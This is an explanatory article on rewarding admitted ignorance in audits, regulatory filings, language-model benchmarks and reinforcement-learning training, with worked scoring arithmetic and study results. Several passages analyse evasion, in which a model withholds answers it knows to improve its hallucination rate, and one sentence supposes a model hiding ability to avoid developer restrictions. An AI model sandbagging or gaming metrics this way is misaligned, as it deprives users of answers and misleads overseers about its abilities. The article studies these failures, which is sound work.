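# Rewarding admitted ignorance in audits, evaluations and model training

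## What it means to give credit for "I don't know"

An ignorance claim is a statement by a person, a company or an AI model that it does not know something, cannot determine it or cannot rule it out. Teachers, regulators, investors and AI developers all have to decide how to treat such claims. If they count every "I don't know" as a failure, people and models without an answer have good reason to invent one, but accepting every such claim without question lets someone withhold an answer they have or avoid looking for one they could easily find. The problem is older than AI. Some standardized tests have long deducted marks for wrong answers to discourage guessing, and auditors have a set form for reporting that they could not reach an opinion.

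In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a language model (a program that generates text in reply to a prompt), for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author. They told it to give a date only if it knew the answer. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

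An auditor can face a similar gap. *AS 3105*, a standard from the PCAOB, the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies, includes a model report about a company that did not count its inventory in either of two years. The company also no longer has evidence of what its older property cost, and its records give the auditor no other way to check the figures. The auditor therefore issues a disclaimer of opinion, which states that it expresses no opinion on the accounts.

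In the last case, an electronics maker buys solder containing tin that may come from a mine that funds an armed group in the Democratic Republic of Congo. A rule of the SEC (2012), the US securities regulator, calls on companies in this position to report the country of origin and their efforts to find the mine. Several traders and a smelter may stand between the company and the mine. GAO's *Conflict Minerals*, a report from the auditing arm of the US Congress, lists smuggling among the obstacles to tracing such minerals, especially gold.

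In each case, one party may or may not know the answer, could look further with more effort, and reports to an overseer who cannot see what it knows. A model with a search tool can look up a birthday in seconds, but a stock count takes staff time, and tracing tin means chasing suppliers who may not reply. The overseer sees only the resulting line of text, audit report or filing. In the audit, the auditor is the one admitting ignorance, but the company is the one that failed to count, so credit for the auditor's candor need not extend to the company.

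### Three kinds of ignorance claim

The statement "We could not determine where our tin came from" may be false, or it may be true, either because no reasonable effort would have found the answer or because nobody tried.

Honest ignorance is most clearly unavoidable when the facts do not exist yet, as with the outcome of a pending lawsuit. The PCAOB accepts that auditors cannot expect conclusive evidence about such an outcome at the time of the audit. They can ordinarily still approve the accounts if the available evidence supports what management says about the matter. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on language models that decline to answer, separates questions that no human or model could answer from questions on which a particular model is too unsure of its reply. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to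 the paper with the birthday question, also counts ambiguous questions among those a model cannot settle. These seem to be a borderline case, since the model could often ask the user what they meant.

Avoidable ignorance is real ignorance that a reasonable inquiry would have removed. The uncounted stock is a clear example, at least on the company's side. Under the PCAOB's standard, an auditor has grounds to qualify or withhold the opinion if evidence about an uncertain matter exists, or once existed, but the auditor cannot get it because the company did not keep its records or management blocked access. The standard treats a shredded file differently from an unsettled lawsuit, even though both leave the auditor without evidence, because somebody could have kept the file.

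A claim of ignorance is false when the person or model making it knows the answer. An auditor who has found serious errors in a set of accounts might prefer to report "no opinion" to avoid a confrontation. The PCAOB forbids this, because an auditor who believes the accounts materially depart from accounting principles has an opinion and must give it. A claim can also be false without any intent to deceive. A model trained on a great many examples of "I don't know" may produce the phrase because it was so common in training, even for a question it would have answered correctly if the wording were slightly different.

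Unavoidable ignorance deserves full credit. The party cannot do better, so penalizing it can only encourage it to hide what it doesn't know. A false claim of ignorance deserves no credit, because the party is withholding what the overseer asked for. Admitting avoidable ignorance should earn more credit than a wrong answer, since the admission is true and an overseer should prefer it to a confident invention. But if it earns as much as admitting ignorance that remains after a proper search, nobody has a reason to search.

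All of these claims can be made in the same sentence, whether the company questioned every supplier, questioned none or has the smelter's name in its purchasing files. Overseers therefore ask for more detail. The PCAOB wants all the substantive reasons for a disclaimer, and the SEC wants an account of the efforts to trace the mineral. These demands help most against the company that never looked, which has nothing to describe unless it lies. They help less against the company that already knows, because it can carry out a search for show and describe that. An overseer needs evidence beyond the company's own account to catch it.

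### Bluffing and evasion

Bluffing is answering confidently without good grounds. Kalai and colleagues borrow the word from written exams, where students hand in plausible answers they have little confidence in. Evasion, the opposite failure, is pleading ignorance to avoid answering or to avoid looking for an answer. *Communicating Uncertainty*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology on experts who advise decision-makers, mentions both. Experts may fear that the people they advise will reward "bravado or waffling over candor", and decision-makers may exaggerate their hesitancy to avoid responsibility.

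A small table places the two failures.

| | Gives an answer | Says "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| **Knows** | Informed answer | Evasion |
| **Does not know** | Bluff | Honest admission |

The overseer can see whether a reply says "I don't know" but not whether the respondent knows the answer. So any reward for "I don't know" goes to honest admissions and evasions alike, unless the overseer finds a way to check.

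Suppose first that a right answer scores 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. Someone with no idea of a person's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of guessing it, so a guess scores about 0.003 points on average. Over a thousand such questions, a guesser would score two or three points more on average than someone who admitted ignorance. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. Model A signals its uncertainty correctly and never makes anything up. Model B is similar but guesses whenever it is unsure, so it scores higher under right-or-wrong marking. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, criticize the use of accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right, as a headline measure for the same reason.

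If "I don't know" always earns the full point, evasion is the best policy for everyone, because no answer can score higher. A party that is 90% sure of its answer expects 0.9 points for giving it and gets 1 for saying "I don't know". A party that is certain gains nothing by answering, and one that would have to look something up has no reason to do so.

A figure in between, such as 0.3 points for an admission, does better. The birthday guesser now prefers to admit ignorance, and the party that is 90% sure prefers to answer. A third party does not know but could find the right answer through a search that takes effort equivalent to 0.2 points. Searching leaves it with 0.8 points, so it searches. If the overseer raises the credit to 0.85, the 90% party still answers, but the third party does better by admitting ignorance than by searching. Credit can therefore discourage searching even when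 it is low enough that confident parties still answer.

This arithmetic assumes that whoever is answering wants to give the right answer once they have it. An exam candidate does, but a company that knows its tin came from an armed group's mine may not, because the truth would hurt it more than admitting ignorance. Giving no credit for "I don't know" would not by itself get such a company to reveal the source.

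Researchers who test language models measure the two failures separately. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one rate for how often a model declines questions it should decline and another, the over-abstention rate, for how often it declines questions that have an answer. A model that replies "I don't know" to everything gets a perfect result on the first and the worst possible result on the second. The results depend heavily on how the tester decides which questions are answerable, since the model may be unable to answer a question that somebody else can.

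### What the credit consists of

A scoring rule can favor "I don't know" over a guess by giving it points or by penalizing wrong answers more heavily. OpenAI recommends both partial credit for appropriate expressions of uncertainty, which is the 0.3 points in the example above, and a heavier penalty for confident errors than for uncertainty. The penalty can be enough by itself. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives models a prompt for mathematics problems in which a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 100. Under this rule, a model can expect to gain from answering only if it is more than about 99% sure.

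A bonus for admitting ignorance and a penalty for errors can create the same incentive for someone who has to take the test anyway. If a right answer earns one point, giving half a point for an admission and nothing for an error leads to the same choices as giving nothing for an admission and taking away a point for an error. Subtracting half a point from each answer's score in the first scheme and doubling the result gives the second scheme. Only the final score changes, and perhaps how the test-taker feels about it.

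Credit can also mean freedom from blame, which depends on how someone looked for the answer. Deloitte's *SEC issues final rule on conflict minerals* explains that a company may not need statements about origin from all of its suppliers, so long as its inquiry is reasonably designed and in good faith. It must also have reason to believe the statements it does collect, which means paying attention to warning signs. A company that meets these conditions earns no points for the gaps in its information, but it is protected from the charge that it broke the rule. By contrast, an exam that gives points for admitting ignorance normally does so whether or not the candidate studied, so even avoidable ignorance can earn credit.

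### Abstention, coverage, calibration and reward

Abstention is declining to answer a question, usually by saying "I don't know", but researchers often use the word more widely. Wen and colleagues count any refusal to answer, including one a model gives because the answer could do harm. They also allow for partial abstention, where a model says it cannot answer and then offers a guess. Refusing to avoid harm is not a claim of ignorance, but it becomes a false one if the model presents its unwillingness as a lack of knowledge. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models that can look things up, the grading instructions count as abstention both phrases such as "I am not sure" and replies that point out a fault in the question. They do not count replies that accept the question as written and answer it without sufficient caveats.

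Coverage is the share of questions a system answers. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) pairs it with the error rate among the answers given. Suppose a model faces 100 questions, answers 60 and gets 16 of those wrong. Its coverage is 60% and its error rate is about 27%. Systems that can abstain typically compute a score for their own uncertainty and answer only when the score is below a cut-off. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes how a stricter cut-off can lower the error rate but leave more questions unanswered. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors but has zero coverage, so an error rate means little without the coverage.

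Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the claims are right. Claims made at 70% confidence, for example, should be true 70% of the time. To measure it, a tester groups the answers by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share that were correct. Suppose the model gave 40 of its 60 answers at 90% confidence and got 32 (80%) right, and gave the other 20 at 60% confidence and got 12 (60%) right. The gaps are ten points and zero, which average just under seven points when weighted by the number of answers in each group.

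A party can be well calibrated and know very little. OpenAI gives the example of a small model that knows no Māori and can simply say so when asked a question in Māori, whereas a model that knows some Māori has to estimate its confidence. Checking calibration also takes many claims because, as *Communicating Uncertainty* points out, no single event can refute a forecast other than 0% or 100%. A tester can therefore check a model's confidence over thousands of questions, but a regulator can't do the same with one filing.

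Scoring affects a language model more than it affects most exam candidates, because developers use scores to train the model. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* describes how the model first learns to predict what comes next in large bodies of text, and how developers then fine-tune it, typically by reinforcement learning from human feedback. In reinforcement learning, the model produces replies, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that if the reward favors long and confident replies over accurate ones, the model shifts toward detailed fabrication. Rewarding "I don't know" makes the model more likely to say it, whether or not it has the answer.

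## Scoring tests so that guessing does not pay

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for an abstention, and deducts L points for a wrong answer, where L is the error penalty. If an answer has a probability p of being right, giving it earns p − L(1 − p) points on average, while abstaining earns 0. Answering therefore has a higher average score than abstaining only if p is greater than L/(1 + L), which is the confidence threshold, t.

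Without a penalty for wrong answers, the threshold t is 0 and any guess is worth making. A penalty of 1 point raises the threshold to 50%, 3 points to 75% and 9 points to 90%.

Half a point for abstaining is equivalent to a one-point penalty for errors, and the same equivalence holds more generally. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t. Answering is then worth p on average, so the test-taker should again answer only when p is greater than t. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t produces the penalty version, in which a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t), or −L. A 3-point penalty for errors and a 75% credit for abstaining therefore make the same choice best on every question.

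Giving credit for abstaining and penalizing wrong answers can lead to different behavior when the test-taker also weighs things outside the test, such as the effort of searching for an answer. A credit of 0.85 for abstaining was enough to deter a search whose effort was equivalent to losing 0.2 points. Under the matching penalty of about 5.7 points, abstaining earns 0, while the same search leaves the test-taker with 0.8 after subtracting the effort. An overseer who wants people to search should prefer the penalty or make the whole test count for more.

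Kalai and colleagues credit C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) with the use of error penalties to control abstention. The paper concerns pattern-recognition systems that may reject an input instead of classifying it. Examiners have also used error penalties when testing people. On a multiple-choice question with five options, a quarter-point penalty for a wrong answer gives a blind guess an expected score of zero, because a one-in-five chance of gaining 1 point balances a four-in-five chance of losing a quarter point. A candidate who can rule out even one option still gains, on average, from guessing.

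Some candidates skip questions even when guessing is a favorable bet. Katherine Baldiga's *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* (2014) describes an experiment using practice questions from SAT II history tests. When wrong answers had no penalty, every participant answered every question. When there was a small penalty and the task was presented as an SAT, women answered significantly fewer questions than men. Men and women did not differ in knowledge or confidence, and attitudes to risk explained only part of the gap. People who skipped questions also scored worse than others who knew as much, so a test that penalizes wrong answers partly measures willingness to guess.

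### Three test-takers and a hundred questions

Suppose three people each know the answers to 60 questions on a 100-question test. The guesser answers those 60 and guesses the other 40, getting 8 right. The honest abstainer answers the 60 and says "I don't know" to the rest. The evader answers only 40 and says "I don't know" to the other 60, including 20 they know the answers to.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at L = 0 | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 |
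|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Guesser** | 68 | 32 | 0 | 68 | 36 | −28 |
| **Honest abstainer** | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| **Evader** | 40 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The guesser ranks first under plain accuracy (the L = 0 column). The honest abstainer moves ahead when the penalty exceeds a quarter of a point, because the guesser then loses more points on its 32 errors than it gains from its 8 lucky answers. The evader also passes the guesser when the penalty exceeds 0.875.

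The evader scores lower than the honest abstainer whatever the penalty L. Neither makes any errors, so L never affects their scores, but the evader loses a full point for each answer it hides. The rule therefore penalizes false claims of ignorance. Evasion is worthwhile only if something outside the score rewards it, as it does for the company with tin from an armed group's mine, and as it might for a model whose developer would restrict it for doing well.

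The score doesn't reveal the evasion, however, because someone who really knew only 40 of the answers could get the same 40 points.

### How benchmarks treat "I don't know"

Most well-known tests of language models set L at 0. In a paper published in *Nature* in April 2026, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) that they had taken from four popular leaderboards in June 2025. Nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". Some were multiple-choice exams without an option to decline. SWE-bench, in which models try to fix faults in real software, gave a broken fix the same score as an admission that the model had no fix.

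WildBench, the tenth, grades replies to real users' requests on a 10-point scale and may give minimal credit for admitting ignorance. But its instructions assign 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with flaws such as factual errors or hallucinations (plausible falsehoods that a model states with confidence). A model could therefore score lower for saying "I don't know" than for making up an answer.

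Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, also reports how well models' stated confidence matches their results. Kalai and colleagues don't think this makes up for scoring by accuracy. A model that answered every question falsely, with 0% confidence each time, would be perfectly calibrated but would still mislead a reader who ignored the confidence ratings.

Testers have changed some of this since the survey. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, now runs a multiple-choice version of Humanity's Last Exam with an option to decline. It also runs a legal benchmark in which work with a material hallucination scores zero, even if it meets every other requirement. That is stricter than WildBench, but L in the formula is still 0, because a doubtful memo scores no lower than an admission that the model can't write a sound one.

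Several separate tests for hallucination exist, but Kalai and colleagues doubt that such tests will be enough while the main leaderboards favor guessing. They compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and abstained on 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on 63.2%. A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini higher, although it made more than three times as many errors.

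The ranking flipped when the researchers told both models that only right answers would count and that they should make their best guess. GPT-5-mini then abstained on 1.5% of the questions and got 21.8% right, while o4-mini got 20.2% right. GPT-5-mini answered about 62 more questions per hundred than before but gained only about 6 right answers, so it seems not to have known the answers to most of the questions it had declined.

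### Stating the penalty in the question

That instruction to guess is a simple case of an open rubric, a statement in the test of how errors and abstentions are scored. Kalai and colleagues propose adding one to existing benchmarks. The question stays the same but is followed by a sentence stating, for example, that an error loses 3 points or that abstaining earns 75% of the credit. Testers have usually applied error penalties only when marking the answers, so the model could not take them into account. With an open rubric, a model can use the stated scoring to decide whether to guess or abstain.

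Kalai and colleagues tried this in February 2026 with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, to find out which kind of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple method of reducing hallucinations. In this method, the model answers a question twice and judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it says "I don't know". The researchers ran all of SimpleQA with and without this check, first with no rubric and then with stated thresholds of 0, 50%, 75% and 90%, which correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9.

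The table gives average points per question, first for the unaided model and then with the check.

| | No rubric, L = 0 | No rubric, L = 1 | Open rubric, L = 0 | Open rubric, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| **GPT-5** | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| **Grok 4** | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
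| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With no rubric and no penalty, the check lowers every model's score, so a developer competing on accuracy would leave it out, even though it prevents many errors. With an open rubric, the check raises every score, including at the higher penalties.

At L = 0, the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers, because abstaining earns nothing and can't improve the score. The small gains in that column show that a developer could build a check that adapts to the stated rule and improves the score under every rule, but they don't show that the original check doesn't reduce accuracy. The experiment used each model's default settings, so it is a poor guide to which of the four models is best.

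Stating the rule raised scores even without the check. At L = 1, disclosing the penalty raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. Claude Opus 4.5 gained most at L = 0, where its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, apparently because it had been declining some questions that it could answer correctly when told to guess.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four unaided models scored below zero, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions. To stay above zero, a model needs more than three right answers for every wrong one at a penalty of 3, and more than nine at a penalty of 9. Every question stated the penalty, and the models generally abstained more as it rose, but not nearly enough. This is quite strong evidence of overconfidence on questions of this kind, at least for models from the start of 2026.

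### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test whose main score includes a penalty for wrong answers. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. One question is about the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, and the right answer is 24.8. A second model grades the answers and would mark "25" as partly correct and "28.0" as wrong. The tested models have no search tool, so they must rely on what they learned in training.

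The score works like the L = 1 rule, with 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention or a partly correct answer. Artificial Analysis divides the total by the number of questions and multiplies by 100, so scores run from −100 to 100. The instructions state that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly, but not how much better, so the rubric is only partly disclosed to the model. A model that is 60% sure should answer if L = 1 and abstain if L = 3, but the instructions don't specify L.

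The grading instructions also cover replies that mix an admission with a guess. In one example, the question is who first proposed a well-known thought experiment about fake barns. The model's reply is that it doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is correct, but the reply counts as an abstention and earns 0. A reader might well have found the two names useful, but the three-way split into right, wrong and abstained gives no credit for them.

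At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8, with an accuracy of 36%. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had an accuracy of 39% but scored lower because they gave wrong answers to 81% and 64%, respectively, of the questions they did not get right. A model that abstained on every question would have scored 0 and come fourth.

A model that answered nothing would have scored 0 and placed fourth. Jackson and colleagues treat this as a limitation and suggest that a later version could cut the penalty for a wrong answer to half a point. A model that answered everything and got half of it right would then score 25 instead of tying with the silent model at 0. But with the smaller penalty, a model would gain by answering whenever it was more than 33% confident, even if it expected to be wrong more often than right. If a wrong answer does as much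 harm as a right answer does good, fourth place is fair, because most of the other models would have done their users more harm than good on these questions. In practice, no model came close to answering nothing, since the lowest attempt rate was 42% and the next lowest was 65%.

The scores have risen a lot since then, even though version 1.1 of the test, from October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives Google's Gemini 4 Carbon a score of 54. Models still differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis measures this with its hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get fully right. The rest are abstentions and partly correct answers. The rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Carbon and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has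 the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published later, on November 17, reports 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Astra's rate of 59% leaves out the questions it got right, so it doesn't mean that 59% of its answers were wrong. Astra had the second-highest accuracy of any model that Artificial Analysis had tested. The next table shows the October rates alongside the other results. The share of wrong answers, the coverage and Opus 5.5's accuracy are estimates calculated from the published figures, and coverage here excludes partly correct answers.

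| | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Coverage | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 4 Argon** | 48% | 4% | 2% | 50% | 46 |
| **Gemini 4 Carbon** | 58% | 11% | 5% | 63% | 54 |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | 65% | 50% | 17% | 83% | 48 |

Argon has the lowest rate of any model on the list, but Carbon gets ten more questions right in every hundred and only about three more wrong, so it scores higher at L = 1. Opus 5.5 gets even more right, although about one in five of its answers is wrong. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a leaderboard for the test, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy at the start of November, at 68%, with a net score of 46. Those two numbers imply that it gave wrong answers to about 22% of all questions, or roughly two-thirds of those it did not get right.

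### What a low guessing rate can hide

Like any error rate, the hallucination rate is zero if a model abstains on everything. In the example of the three test-takers, the honest abstainer and the evader both have a rate of 0%, so the measure does not distinguish between them.

A model can improve its rate by withholding answers it knows, even if it keeps making the same errors. Suppose a model answers 60 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 20. Of the 40 questions it didn't get right, it answered half wrongly, so its rate is 50%. If it then says "I don't know" to 20 of the questions it used to answer correctly, its 20 wrong answers are out of 60, and the rate falls to 33%. The user has lost 20 correct answers and been spared no errors. The net score falls from 40 to 20, reflecting this loss.

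A fall in the rate is an improvement if accuracy holds steady, because the new abstentions must have replaced answers that weren't right. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported such a fall in September, from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its later GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. If accuracy and coverage fall too, the model may have become more cautious about everything, including what it knows.

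Artificial Analysis (2026) gives AA-Omniscience 15% of the weight in its main index of model ability, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for "non-hallucination". If the second part is 100% minus the hallucination rate, a model that refused every question would get a third of the available credit, whereas the net score would give it 0. Because accuracy carries more weight, a capable model has little to gain from refusing everything, but a weak one that mostly guesses wrong could improve its total that way.

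### Who should choose the penalty

The penalty for a wrong answer, L, can determine which model wins. On the older version of AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported net scores of 42 for Argon and 43 for GPT-6 Astra. Argon had an accuracy of 50% and a hallucination rate of 15%, while Astra had 63% and 51%. With no penalty, Astra would win by 13 points. With a penalty of 3, the same answers would give Argon about 27 points and Astra about 5.

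Neither penalty suits everyone. Kalai and colleagues compare making up the meaning of an acronym with making up the capacity limit of an elevator. Overstating the elevator's limit is worse than understating it, so a single value of L doesn't fit all the wrong answers to even one question. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that a model should never make up facts, but that in other work, such as coding a new feature, an attempt can be useful even if it might fail. Much of the difference probably depends on how easily the user can catch a mistake. A programmer can run the code and see it fail, but a patient who asks about a drug dose may have no way to check the reply before acting on it.

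The people who would suffer from an error are usually in the best position to say how bad it would be, but Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. In most conversations, the developer therefore sets the threshold t by default, through training. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models only rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, which is consistent with any penalty above zero for a wrong answer.

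A tester can publish the shares of right, wrong and abstained answers and let a hospital or a software company apply its own penalty for errors. The result may not fit that penalty, though, because the model answered under the tester's instructions. Astra might have abstained far more often, and closed some of the gap with Argon, if it had been told that each error would lose 9 points. Running the test several times with different stated penalties would give a hospital better information. The hospital could look up the result closest to its own stakes and put the same instruction in its own system.

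### Obedience and self-knowledge

To do well under an open rubric, a model has to judge how likely its answer is to be right and act on the stated threshold. A fair objection is that the score mixes these two abilities, since a model might judge its answers accurately but ignore the threshold, or follow the threshold while unable to tell which of its answers are good.

Suppose three models would each get 70 out of 100 questions right if they answered them all, and the rubric gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a skipped question and −9 for a wrong answer. The first model answers everything despite the penalty and scores −200. The second answers 40 questions chosen at random, gets 28 right and 12 wrong, and scores −80. The third also answers 40, but selects the answers it has reason to trust, gets 38 right and 2 wrong, and scores 20. The second model beats the first by 120 points even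 though it is no better at telling which of its answers are right.

A tester can separate the two abilities by running the test at several thresholds and comparing coverage and error rates as well as total scores. If coverage falls as the penalty rises, the model is responding to the instruction. If the share of its answers that are wrong also falls, it is choosing which questions to drop. In the example, that share is 30% for each of the first two models and 5% for the last. A model may also abstain more merely because the prompt offers the option, and the same comparison would help to detect this.

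Kalai and colleagues don't regard the mixture as a flaw. They think that a good student both knows the material and can tell when a guess is appropriate, and that a model that adjusts to the stakes is more useful than one that can't. That seems right for a company that writes the threshold into its instructions. It is less reassuring for someone who asks about a drug dose without mentioning risk, because a test with a stated rubric doesn't measure whether the model can work out the stakes for itself. Kalai and colleagues accept that tests without a stated rubric are closer to ordinary use and could measure this ability if their scores reflected the harm each error would do. Someone would then have to assign a number to each harm, a judgment that stating the penalty was meant to avoid.

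## Training models with a reward for abstaining

A developer can penalize errors during training so that a model abstains when it is unsure, even if the user never mentions risk. Training for mathematics and coding has often used a simpler scheme that rewards only right answers. "I don't know" then gets no more reward than a wrong answer, and models trained this way abstain less often.

### What right-or-wrong rewards do to abstention

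Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how much less often four small, freely available models declined unanswerable questions after training. They trained each model on about 40,000 competition math problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. On a set of unanswerable math word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% before this training and 8% after it. All four models declined less often on all three sets of unanswerable questions, and most of their refusal rates ended at 2% or lower.

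In one problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, and the solver must use the average of the rest to work out which one. The original version says the numbers start with 1. Without that detail, the problem has no single answer, but a model trained in the usual way assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

Shi and colleagues call this loss the hallucination tax. To reduce it, they had another model, o3-mini, make some of the training problems unanswerable by deleting a key fact or making it vague. They replaced 10% of the training set with these problems and gave a reward of 1 for answering "I don't know" to them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then declined 85% of the unanswerable word problems instead of 8%, though the smallest of the four models declined only 4%. Accuracy on solvable problems mostly fell by 5 points or less, but it fell by as much as 10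 on a set of 40 competition problems.

This remedy depends on knowing which problems have no answer. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that about 87% of the problems o3-mini had altered to make them unanswerable were as intended. If a faulty problem still had an answer, training rewarded the model for declining a problem it might have solved.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on a much wider range of questions. It combines 20 datasets and has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. In one, a dog's owner asks how much prednisone to give after a vet prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't state the dog's weight. Other questions rest on a false premise or concern events after the model's training. The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. A separate model judges the replies,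 and it matched human judgments on 88% of a sample.

Two models fine-tuned for step-by-step reasoning had recall 24% lower on average than the models they came from. Recall fell even in math and science, where the fine-tuning had raised accuracy. Both models had learned largely by imitating another model's worked solutions, so they test the reward only indirectly. Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training, provides more direct evidence. Recall generally rose while the models learned from example replies and from preferences between replies. It then fell after the final stage, which rewarded right answers to math problems and compliance with instructions that a program could check.

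The reasoning models often gave a definite answer even when their working expressed doubt, so part of the problem is that the doubt doesn't carry through to the answer. More reasoning raised accuracy but left recall unchanged or lower. A prompt describing when to abstain helped. Size made almost no difference among Llama models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

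Later models have improved somewhat. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5's reasoning version declined 53% of the AbstentionBench questions it should have declined, compared with 44% for its predecessor, o3. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to abstain and compared it with three much larger commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. On questions with no known answer, the small model did best on a score that counts both missed and unwarranted abstentions. This fits the earlier finding that making a model bigger does not by itself teach it to abstain.

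### How TruthRL works

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models with the L = 1 rule, under which a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. The training questions came from CRAG, a factual question set, and in one version the model also received up to 50 web pages per question. The prompt included an instruction to answer "I don't know" if uncertain. For each question, the model generated a group of replies, with enough randomness that they could differ.

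A second language model grades each reply by comparing it with a reference answer. When asked how many times Lizzo has won the Grammy for Album of the Year, the model replied 0. The reference answer was a sentence explaining that she never has, and the grader correctly accepted the reply. A program matching words could easily have marked it wrong. When the researchers replaced the grader with simple rules, the model ended up abstaining on most questions, a case of abstention collapse.

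Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) then compares the replies within each group. It calculates each reply's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the reply's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of their spread. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, while another term keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

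Suppose the model writes eight replies to a hard question, of which six are wrong and two say "I don't know". The average reward is −0.75, so each abstention has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong answer about −0.6. On an easier question, five replies are right, one is wrong and two say "I don't know". The average is now 0.5, and each abstention has an advantage of about −0.7. An abstention's advantage is positive when wrong answers outnumber right ones in its group and negative when the reverse is true, which matches the 50% threshold for L = 1.

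For comparison, Wei and colleagues trained the same models with a right-or-wrong reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for everything else. On the hard question above, all eight replies would earn −1, and the model would learn nothing from them. On the easier one, an abstention would earn the same −1 as an error. Abstaining never earns more than answering under this reward, and the abstention rate soon fell to nearly zero.

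### What TruthRL gained and lost

The researchers trained Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG and tested them on CRAG and three other sets of factual questions. The table gives the average percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, in that order. The abstention percentage is 100 minus the other two.

| | Untrained | Right-or-wrong reward | TruthRL |
|---|---|---|---|
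| **Llama, with documents** | 37.7 / 54.1 / 8.2 | 52.2 / 47.7 / 0.1 | 44.4 / 18.8 / 36.8 |
| **Llama, from memory** | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0.0 | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 |
| **Qwen, with documents** | 38.6 / 46.5 / 14.9 | 47.9 / 50.1 / 2.0 | 37.6 / 14.6 / 47.8 |
| **Qwen, from memory** | 22.7 / 61.4 / 15.9 | 28.6 / 70.6 / 0.8 | 18.6 / 12.9 / 68.5 |

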